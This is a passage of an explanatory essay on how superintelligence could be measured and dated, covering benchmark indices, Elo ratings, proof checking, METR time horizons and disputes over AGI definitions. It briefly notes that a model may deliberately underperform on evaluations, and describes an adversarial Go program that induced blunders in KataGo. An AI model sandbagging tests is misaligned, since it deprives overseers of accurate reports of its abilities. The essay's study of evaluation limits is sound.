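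Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate p from the results of smaller groups. They checked the method by giving models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking them to estimate the full sample's results, which the researchers already knew. On a set of public reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 when using the subgroup's own results. On an international school test, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates followed the true results less closely than the subgroup's unadjusted results did. Estimating the world population's results from a full sample is a larger step, and nobody has the data to check it.

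They also tried to link the scale to existing written criteria that grade how much of each ability a task demands. The share of people who succeed fell by a factor of about 32 with each additional grade for the amount of material in a task and about 5 for the knowledge it requires, but it hardly fell for comprehension. A machine two grades above typical people in knowledge may therefore have a much smaller lead than one two grades above them in handling large amounts of material.

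Scales of this kind also stop at the limit of human ability, where superintelligence begins. The world has about 8 billion people, so a question that only one of them can answer has a difficulty of about 9.9. If nobody can answer it, p is zero and the formula gives no finite number. An examiner could extend the written criteria beyond that point, but there would be no human results to show how far apart the new grades are.

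### Combining many tests into one index

A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for scoring AI models, covers only a limited range of difficulty. Older models fail all the tasks on a hard benchmark, and newer ones solve all the tasks on an easy one. To compare models that never took the same benchmark, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions at the same time. Their formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

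score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly the score rises with capability. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. With α = 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, each model is one unit above its own benchmark. A third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so it is two units above the first and one below the second. The hard benchmark is therefore three units harder than the easy one, and the new model is three units ahead of the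 old one. In practice, the scores don't fit exactly, so a computer searches for the values with the smallest overall error. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The result is roughly an interval scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all and halving every α. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark, which gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. Percentage differences between capabilities aren't meaningful, because they depend on where the zero is. GPT-5's value is 66% higher than GPT-4's, but if the zero were ten units lower, the values would be 11.60 and 12.65, a difference of only 9%. Gaps between capabilities can still be compared. The model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 wherever the zero is.

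*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is also the basis of a public index that uses different units. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on that index, with an uncertainty range from 152 to 158, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a similar index to track the price of AI services and likewise calls its zero and unit arbitrary.

An index like this could define "far surpasses" as, for example, a lead of three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues consider using that gap as a unit but admit that people have only a vague sense of its size. They also found that capability on the index closely tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, a measure that is easier to picture.

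The index also depends on which tasks are chosen. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. They also accept that one number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models tend to do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while the opposite is true for some of Google's Gemini models. An analysis of nearly the same data found that a second number, which its author called "Claudiness", accounts for much of what the first one misses.

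AI companies have also considered pretraining loss, a measure that needs no benchmark questions. It indicates how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training, and a lower loss is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits on AI development. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

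Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the later stage of training, when it practises solving problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives the example of three versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. Companies also measure loss with their own software, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the figures.

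None of these indices includes people, though a group of people could easily be added as one more entry in the table of scores. People would rank above the models on some benchmarks and below them on others. Romero and colleagues report that the best models scored 85% to 88% on a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the field averaged about 70%. Around the same time, those models were scoring below 1% on games that members of the public could finish. The formula would place people somewhere between the positions these two tests imply, depending mainly on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contained.

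## Judging an intelligence greater than the judge's own

People write, mark and calibrate all of these tests, so the tests may stop working once a machine is far more intelligent than its examiners. A teacher who can't follow a proof can't grade it, and a beginner watching two chess masters can't tell which one is making better moves. These examples don't prove that a less intelligent judge can't assess a more intelligent one at all.

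### Predicting decisions and recognising results

The argument usually starts from a problem the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met when an editor turned down his story about a human with amplified intelligence, on the grounds that nobody could write it. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, generalizes this to the claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well by making the same moves. Simple domains are an exception. If only one square prevents a loss at noughts and crosses, a child can predict where a superintelligence will play.

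Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof assumes that people predict unaided and in time. Someone who had the machine's program could work out every decision by hand, perhaps billions of years late, and nobody would call that person superintelligent. Someone might also predict the machine by running a second copy of it. *Vinge's Principle* allows for this, since its claim is only that people lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid".

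With that restriction the conclusion is convincing, but it is about predicting decisions. Recognising superintelligence means judging results, and Yampolskiy doesn't claim that this is impossible. He accepts that statistical predictions can still beat chance, and that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win without knowing which moves it would make.

In a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained the difference between predicting an intelligent agent's actions and predicting their outcome. He imagines watching the world champion Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. As a much weaker player, Yudkowsky could only guess the move that seemed best to him, so he would predict the same move for both men in the same position. He would still expect Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar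 city can't predict any of the driver's turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport.

The difference remains even if the weaker player assigns probabilities to the moves. Suppose a beginner is playing a strong chess program that has 20 legal moves, and he gives each a 5% chance. A second opponent picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the beginner would assign. His forecast of any single move is the same for both opponents, but he should expect to lose to the program because he knows it chooses moves that lead to a win. He may well beat the random opponent.

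That knowledge usually comes from a record of earlier games. A beginner can read the record because the rules of chess determine who won. Judging is harder when the judge can't tell a good result from a bad one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who doesn't recognise the blueprint for a modern air conditioner as a solution. But the same person could feel the cold air from the finished machine. Judging a result takes less understanding than judging a plan, as long as somebody carries out the plan and the judge can perceive what it achieves.

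### How far above the best human

A judge who can see that a machine is better may still not know how much better. IQ doesn't measure that difference, because it is a rank within a population. Psychologists convert each rank to a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 44 has an IQ of 130 or higher, which is at least two standard deviations above the average. The highest-ranked person among 8 billion would be about 6.3 standard deviations above it, with an IQ of about 195.

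A machine that outperformed everyone alive would therefore have an IQ somewhere above 195, and the scale couldn't place it more precisely. An IQ of 300 would mean a rank of one in 10^40, but only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so the number has no meaning on this scale. Actual tests reach their limit at much lower scores. A publisher that tries a test on 2,000 people can't establish any rank beyond one in 2,000, which is an IQ of about 149.

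Chess players use a scale without this limit, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It compares players with each other instead of with a population. If A's rating is d points higher than B's, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings, each player expects 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 0.99. After each game, a player who did better than the formula predicted gains points and the opponent loses them.

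The scale can extend past the best human because programs can be rated against other programs. Suppose a program scores 0.91 against a grandmaster rated 2,800, which puts it at 3,200. A later program scores 0.91 against the first, which puts it at 3,600. The formula predicts that the later program would score 0.99 against the grandmaster, even if the two never play. Nobody has to understand either program's moves, because the rules of chess determine the result of each game.

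Still, how high ratings can go depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, no player can be rated far above a sensible child. Chess allows much higher ratings, but even a perfect player could gain no more points once its opponents had learned to draw every game.

The formula also assumes that strength is a single number, which can fail. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The new program won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, but it lost easily to amateurs. KataGo beats the amateurs, who beat the new program, which beats KataGo, so no three ratings can describe the results. An examiner who saw only the games against KataGo would have judged the new program the best Go player in the world.

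### Checking answers that the judge could never find

A judge can also set a problem and check the answer. Checking an answer often takes far less ability than finding it, as with the factors of a very large number. People can even write such problems without being able to solve them, by multiplying two large primes and asking a machine for the factors.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of work that a less intelligent judge can check, especially since computers can do the checking. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. Checking requires no insight into why the proof works, so Lean can check a proof by a much more capable mind as easily as one by a student.

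One example is from 2026, when an AI model settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which transform vectors in a way that respects addition and scaling. Stretching a rubber sheet sideways, for example, changes the direction of most arrows drawn on it. A horizontal arrow gets longer but stays on the same line, so that line is an invariant subspace, meaning that the operator sends every vector on it to a vector on the same line. When the vectors are finite lists of two or more complex numbers, every operator has an invariant line. For decades, mathematicians could not determine whether something similar holds for infinite lists. Formally, the question is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has an invariant closed subspace other than zero and the whole space.

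On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator without a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

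Checking has sometimes taken longer in this field. The mathematician Per Enflo found a similar counterexample for a wider class of spaces in the 1970s. He submitted the full paper in 1981, but it was so long and complex that the journal didn't publish it until 1987.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. That is manageable here, since the question can be stated in a few lines using standard definitions. The result therefore shows that a machine found something generations of specialists had missed, but not how much further the machine could go.

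Some true claims have no proof short enough for anyone to read. A judge can sometimes verify these by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. Otherwise the friend can only guess, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ.

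Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power checks the claims of a prover that has unlimited power but that the verifier doesn't trust. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that if a computer can answer a question using an amount of memory that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length, a verifier with a similar limit on its time can check the answer. For example, it can check who wins certain board games with perfect play, on boards of any size, provided that the number of moves also grows only as a fixed power of the board's size. Working out the winner may take exponentially longer than checking the prover's claim.

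A verifier can check even more by questioning two provers who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) showed in *MIP\* = RE* that two such provers can convince a weak verifier that a given program halts, whenever it does halt, even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe.

These theorems show that a lesser mind can sometimes assess a greater one. A judge can be weaker than the machine by any margin and still catch its false answers with near certainty. But the method only works for questions with an exact definition, and the machine must be strong enough to act as the prover.

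### Work without an answer key

Much intellectual work, including research plans, novels and economic policies, has no check like Lean. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check success. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

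The same article describes two open-ended tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's employees considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it sets for employees.

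A low mark from a human judge could mean that the work was poor or that the judge didn't appreciate it. At present, poor work is much more likely to be the reason, because the judges can point to ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it also focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

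The second explanation would be harder to rule out if the machine were far better than its judges. If human philosophers provide the reference scores for philosophical arguments, a machine that understood the arguments better than they did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

Sometimes the judge can wait for the outcome. Someone with no medical training could compare a machine with the best doctors by randomly assigning patients to one or the other and counting how many recover. That may take years, and it requires agreement about what a good outcome is, which people have far more for infections than for tax policy.

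### Catching contradictions

Evaluators can find some mistakes without waiting or knowing the right answer, by looking for answers that cannot all be correct. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They tested a strong chess program on pairs of positions that differ only in a way that doesn't matter, such as a mirror image, and found cases where it favoured one side in the first position and the other side in the second. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would improve over the years and then worsen, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

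When a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and a judge can see this without any skill at chess, forecasting or law. But consistent answers can also be wrong. A forecaster that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance passes the most basic consistency check, even though its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

The later paper *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's consistency reveals about its accuracy. It calculated how much money a trader could make from the model's contradictions. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell it one ticket for each party, at 60 cents each, that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least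 20 cents whoever wins. Models that lost less money this way also tended to forecast real outcomes more accurately.

Consistency is therefore useful evidence about forecasters whose predictions can't be checked for years. It is less useful for deciding whether a machine is superintelligent. The chess program contradicted itself and could still beat the people who caught it, so a few contradictions don't disprove superhuman ability. A machine could also pass every consistency check without being superhuman.

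### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is meant to express a model's ability in a unit that people understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They found that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, which means it can be expected to complete about half of the tasks that take people that long. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

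METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With σ as in the formula for benchmark scores, we can write the curve as

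p = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes.

These percentages are averages over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

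To find h, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and in early 2026 those were running out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

A calculation shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take people 16 hours, and β is again 0.6. A model with a time horizon of 64 hours would succeed on 77% of those tasks, and one with a time horizon of 256 hours on 92%. If there are only ten such tasks, the weaker model would still solve nine or more of them about 29% of the time. The examiner couldn't reliably tell the two models apart, even though one has four times the other's time horizon.

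A test's ceiling is the level above which it no longer distinguishes between better performers. In May 2026, METR put the ceiling of its task set at about 16 hours and warned that longer measurements were unreliable. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

By the autumn, METR was basing its judgements partly on other evidence. It called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, relying mainly on one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer tests in November. The tests include much longer tasks and open-ended ones, and the paper's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

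*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human times are uncertain too. METR leaves out the times of people who failed a task, and uses an estimate when nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than other professionals by as much as individuals typically differ, the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth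 rate is more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The largest discrepancy is between METR's tasks and everyday work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) considers this a bias towards tidy problems. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the length of tasks that models complete inside the companies. Naam compared these with estimates of what METR's method would give for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

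Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam derived the estimates from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, and some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone. But it is hard to explain a factor of 33 this way. The gap suggests that a time horizon describes one kind of work and doesn't carry over to a whole job, as METR also says.

A model may also perform below its ability, either deliberately or because it was prompted poorly, so a score it gets without cheating is only a lower bound on what it can do.

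METR can raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks, but each one makes the human baseline more expensive. A 2,000-hour task would occupy a professional for about a year, and several people would have to try it to produce a meaningful average. There is no human time to record for tasks that no person could finish in a lifetime, and a superintelligence would differ most from people on those tasks.

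## Whether the arrival of superintelligence has a date

Even with a perfect daily record of how well machines did every kind of intellectual work, examiners might be unable to name the day superintelligence arrived, because the word may be too vague to pick out a single day.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, but "prime" isn't, because every whole number either is prime or isn't. The best-known puzzle about vague words is the paradox of the heap, which historians credit to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But then someone who takes away 9,999 grains, one at a time, is left with a heap of one grain.

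The two ends of a gradual process can be very different even if no single step turns one into the other. The reasoning that leads to a heap with one grain ignores this, and it also seems to show, just as absurdly, that gradual progress can never produce a superintelligence. A chess computer from the 1990s was not superintelligent, and if a machine isn't superintelligent today, one more day of small improvements won't make it so.

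The phrases "much smarter" and "practically every field" make Bostrom's definition vague in the same way. Machines had overtaken people at arithmetic by the 1940s, at chess by the late 1990s and at Go by the late 2010s. In 2026 they solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve, but still did poorly at designing useful AI evaluations. If machines overtake people in the remaining fields over many years, "practically every field" will gradually become a fair description, and there will be no particular day on which it becomes one.

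### Unknown dates and missing dates

People may not know a date because they lack information. If a company's model solves a famous problem overnight and nobody reads the logs for a month, the solution still has an exact date, which people can find in the logs. But parents who watched their child every day can't name the day the child grew up, and more information wouldn't help them.

Philosophers disagree about why we can't find a sharp boundary for vague words such as "superintelligent". Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that these words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On this view, superintelligence will have a first day, but nobody will be able to identify it. Other philosophers think that the way people use such words doesn't set a sharp boundary, which would mean that there is no exact date to know. Some of them hold that a statement about a borderline case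 is neither true nor false, and others that it is true to some degree.

Either way, we cannot know the exact day. The 2021 claim that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived could therefore be true for a reason unrelated to algorithms. The claim would then be much less worrying, because people could still recognise a clear case of superintelligence without knowing when it began, just as parents know that their thirty-year-old has grown up.

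### Three definitions met in three years

Precise definitions of superintelligence would give exact dates for its arrival, but people would have to choose among the definitions. Suppose everyone agrees on a list of 100 intellectual domains and on how to tell whether a machine is far ahead of the best human in each. One definition requires such a lead in 90 domains, another in 95 and a third in 99. Suppose also that a machine reaches 90 at the start of 2031, 95 at the start of 2034 and 99 at the start of 2040, and that machines never lose a lead.

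Before 2031, "superintelligence has arrived" is false under all three definitions, and from 2040 it is true under all three. In 2036, it is true under the first two and false under the third. That year, people with the same test results could still disagree about whether it has arrived, and more tests wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

According to supervaluationism, one philosophical view of vagueness, a vague statement is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise. Oddly, this means that in 2041 it would be true that superintelligence had arrived in some particular year, since each definition picks one. But it wouldn't be true of 2031, 2034 or any other year that superintelligence had arrived then, because the definitions pick different years.

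The unsettled period has no sharp start or end either, because someone might reasonably count a lead in 89 domains as superintelligence. Still, "not before about 2031, and by about 2040" is a useful answer, and it doesn't require choosing a definition.

### Whether timelines are category errors

Majumdar objects more radically to dates, calling AGI timelines "category errors". Majumdar defines general intelligence only relative to a choice of tasks, weights, scoring and resources. On this definition, no event turns a system from "non-AGI" into "AGI" independently of those choices, and a prediction that omits them has no formal meaning. Majumdar also rejects "human-level intelligence" as a standard, since people differ widely in abilities, education and access to tools.

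Once someone makes the choices, including how much weight each ability gets, the arrival has an exact date. In the earlier example, a person scores 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on physical tasks, and a machine scores 0.9 and 0.3. Suppose the machine's physical score rises by 0.05 a year and nothing else changes. If mathematics gets half the weight, the machine draws level with the person after two years, when both have a weighted average of 0.65. If mathematics gets 20% of the weight, the machine takes eight years, and both average 0.74.

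After ten years the machine matches the person on physical tasks too, so it is ahead under any weighting that gives mathematics some weight. People who disagree about the weights can therefore agree that the machine will overtake the person within ten years. Such disagreements matter even less for superintelligence, which requires a lead in nearly everything.

"Category error" is therefore too strong. A question is a category error if no additional detail could give it an answer, as with asking what the number seven weighs. Asking when summer begins is just incomplete, because it can be answered once someone specifies the hemisphere. Majumdar's formal result supports only the milder criticism of incompleteness, since it allows claims about AGI that specify those choices. That criticism is fair, because many predictions leave them out.

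### Whether human-level AI already exists

People already disagree about the date of AGI, an easier standard than superintelligence. In October 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Noema* magazine that AGI was already here. They accepted that models such as ChatGPT had many flaws, but expected people to look back on them as the first real examples of AGI, just as people now regard the 1945 ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

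The comparison also shows why hindsight may not settle when superintelligence arrived. Konrad Zuse's Z3 ran programs in 1941, but it used electrical relays instead of electronics. Britain's Colossus was electronic and working by early 1944, but its designers built it for codebreaking. ENIAC was electronic and general-purpose, but a machine in Manchester was the first to run a program stored in electronic memory, in 1948. Historians know these dates well, but which one marks the first computer still depends on what counts as a computer.

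In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They write that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary on the philosophy website Daily Nous. They think people can still recognise clear cases, since humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

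Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, according to Johnson, who described the article for their university. The first covers the ability needed to pass a Turing test. In one test in 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads. The third is superhuman performance, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They claim only the first two levels for current models and argue that critics often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

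In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term. They also dispute the evidence that AGI has arrived, reporting that models can match people's verdicts on the reliability of news sources while using different criteria. When there was little evidence to go on, people often withheld judgement, but models tended to answer confidently.

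Other critics focus on what happens inside the machine. In a reply on the Daily Nous page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a table that lists a suitable response to every possible typed input. A machine that looked up its answers in this table could do any task that people do through a keyboard, but Maudlin denies that it would be intelligent. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that focuses on what a system does.

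Some people deny that AGI will ever arrive. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. By contrast, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested that some existing models had already reached a kind of AGI. Her evidence was that Claude coded about as well as the company's best software engineers.

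### Disagreements about facts and about words

One way to separate these disagreements is to ask which would remain if everyone had complete results for everything the models can do. Those are at least partly about what words mean, and the rest are about facts.

The evidence on whether models cope with unfamiliar problems is changing quickly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, but by June METR could find no upper limit to Claude Mythos 5's abilities on its software tasks. The critics also discounted AI solutions to some open mathematical problems, partly because problems can stay open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That reason doesn't apply to the long-studied invariant subspace problem. The critics have a better case on open-ended work, as Epoch AI's trial of models on its own tasks showed.

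The dispute over whether general intelligence requires control of a body is mostly about definitions. Chen and colleagues don't require it, and point out that physical limitations did not diminish Stephen Hawking's intelligence. Daniel Story, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, objects that they defined AGI by the tasks humans can do, some of which involve movement. Both sides agree that a chatbot can't fold laundry, but they disagree about whether that counts against calling it generally intelligent.

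Complete results wouldn't settle Maudlin's objection either, because it concerns whether intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers. This matters less for superintelligence, which most people define by performance. A lookup table that discovered better medicines than any scientist would be just as useful whether or not it counted as intelligent, and a hostile one would be just as dangerous.

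Sometimes a claim mixes two definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison, but their definition requires all ten of the abilities they list. "Many tasks" is a much lower standard, and the comparison with an educated adult makes the argument sound as if it meets the stricter one.

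### What the leaders of AI companies have said

Company leaders have used several terms for the threshold, often without defining them. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and the following month Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it was in sight. In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point when AI can improve itself and progress becomes very rapid.

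OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that future observers might see Astra as the model that marked its arrival, according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) interprets this as a historical claim rather than a measurement. The first smartphone began an era even though it lacked many features of later ones, and Astra might do the same.

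None of these statements means that superintelligence has already arrived. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported Altman's prediction that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. A model slightly smarter than every human could fit that description, but a superintelligence has to be far smarter.

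### Fixing the date by agreement

Laws often set an exact date for a gradual change. People grow up slowly, but in many countries they legally become adults on their eighteenth birthday. OpenAI and Microsoft tried something similar for AGI, because large sums of money depended on when it arrived.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, without specifying how to measure this. A 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test instead, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is more precise, but profits also depend on prices,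 costs and competitors, so a system could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). That month, a new agreement with Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. So OpenAI had a reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a late one. An independent panel could deal with that conflict of interest, but it would still need a definition of AGI, and OpenAI's summary of the agreement didn't include one.

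OpenAI had not declared AGI when it and Microsoft changed their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. Quartz (2026) explained that Microsoft no longer had to assess whether OpenAI had achieved AGI before determining its obligations. The terms now depended on calendar dates instead of an event whose date the companies might have disputed. When reporters asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

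Altman and Brockman have since proposed thresholds for superintelligence itself. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable it can become relative to people, and to prove they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model would cross a threshold on that scale on an exact date. But they haven't proposed a number for the first limit, and models with nearly the same loss can differ considerably in ability.

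### Rules for forecasting questions

People who run forecasting competitions face the same problem, because they eventually have to score predictions. On the website Metaculus, each question has resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding what happened and when. One question is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on sets of expert questions and programming problems.

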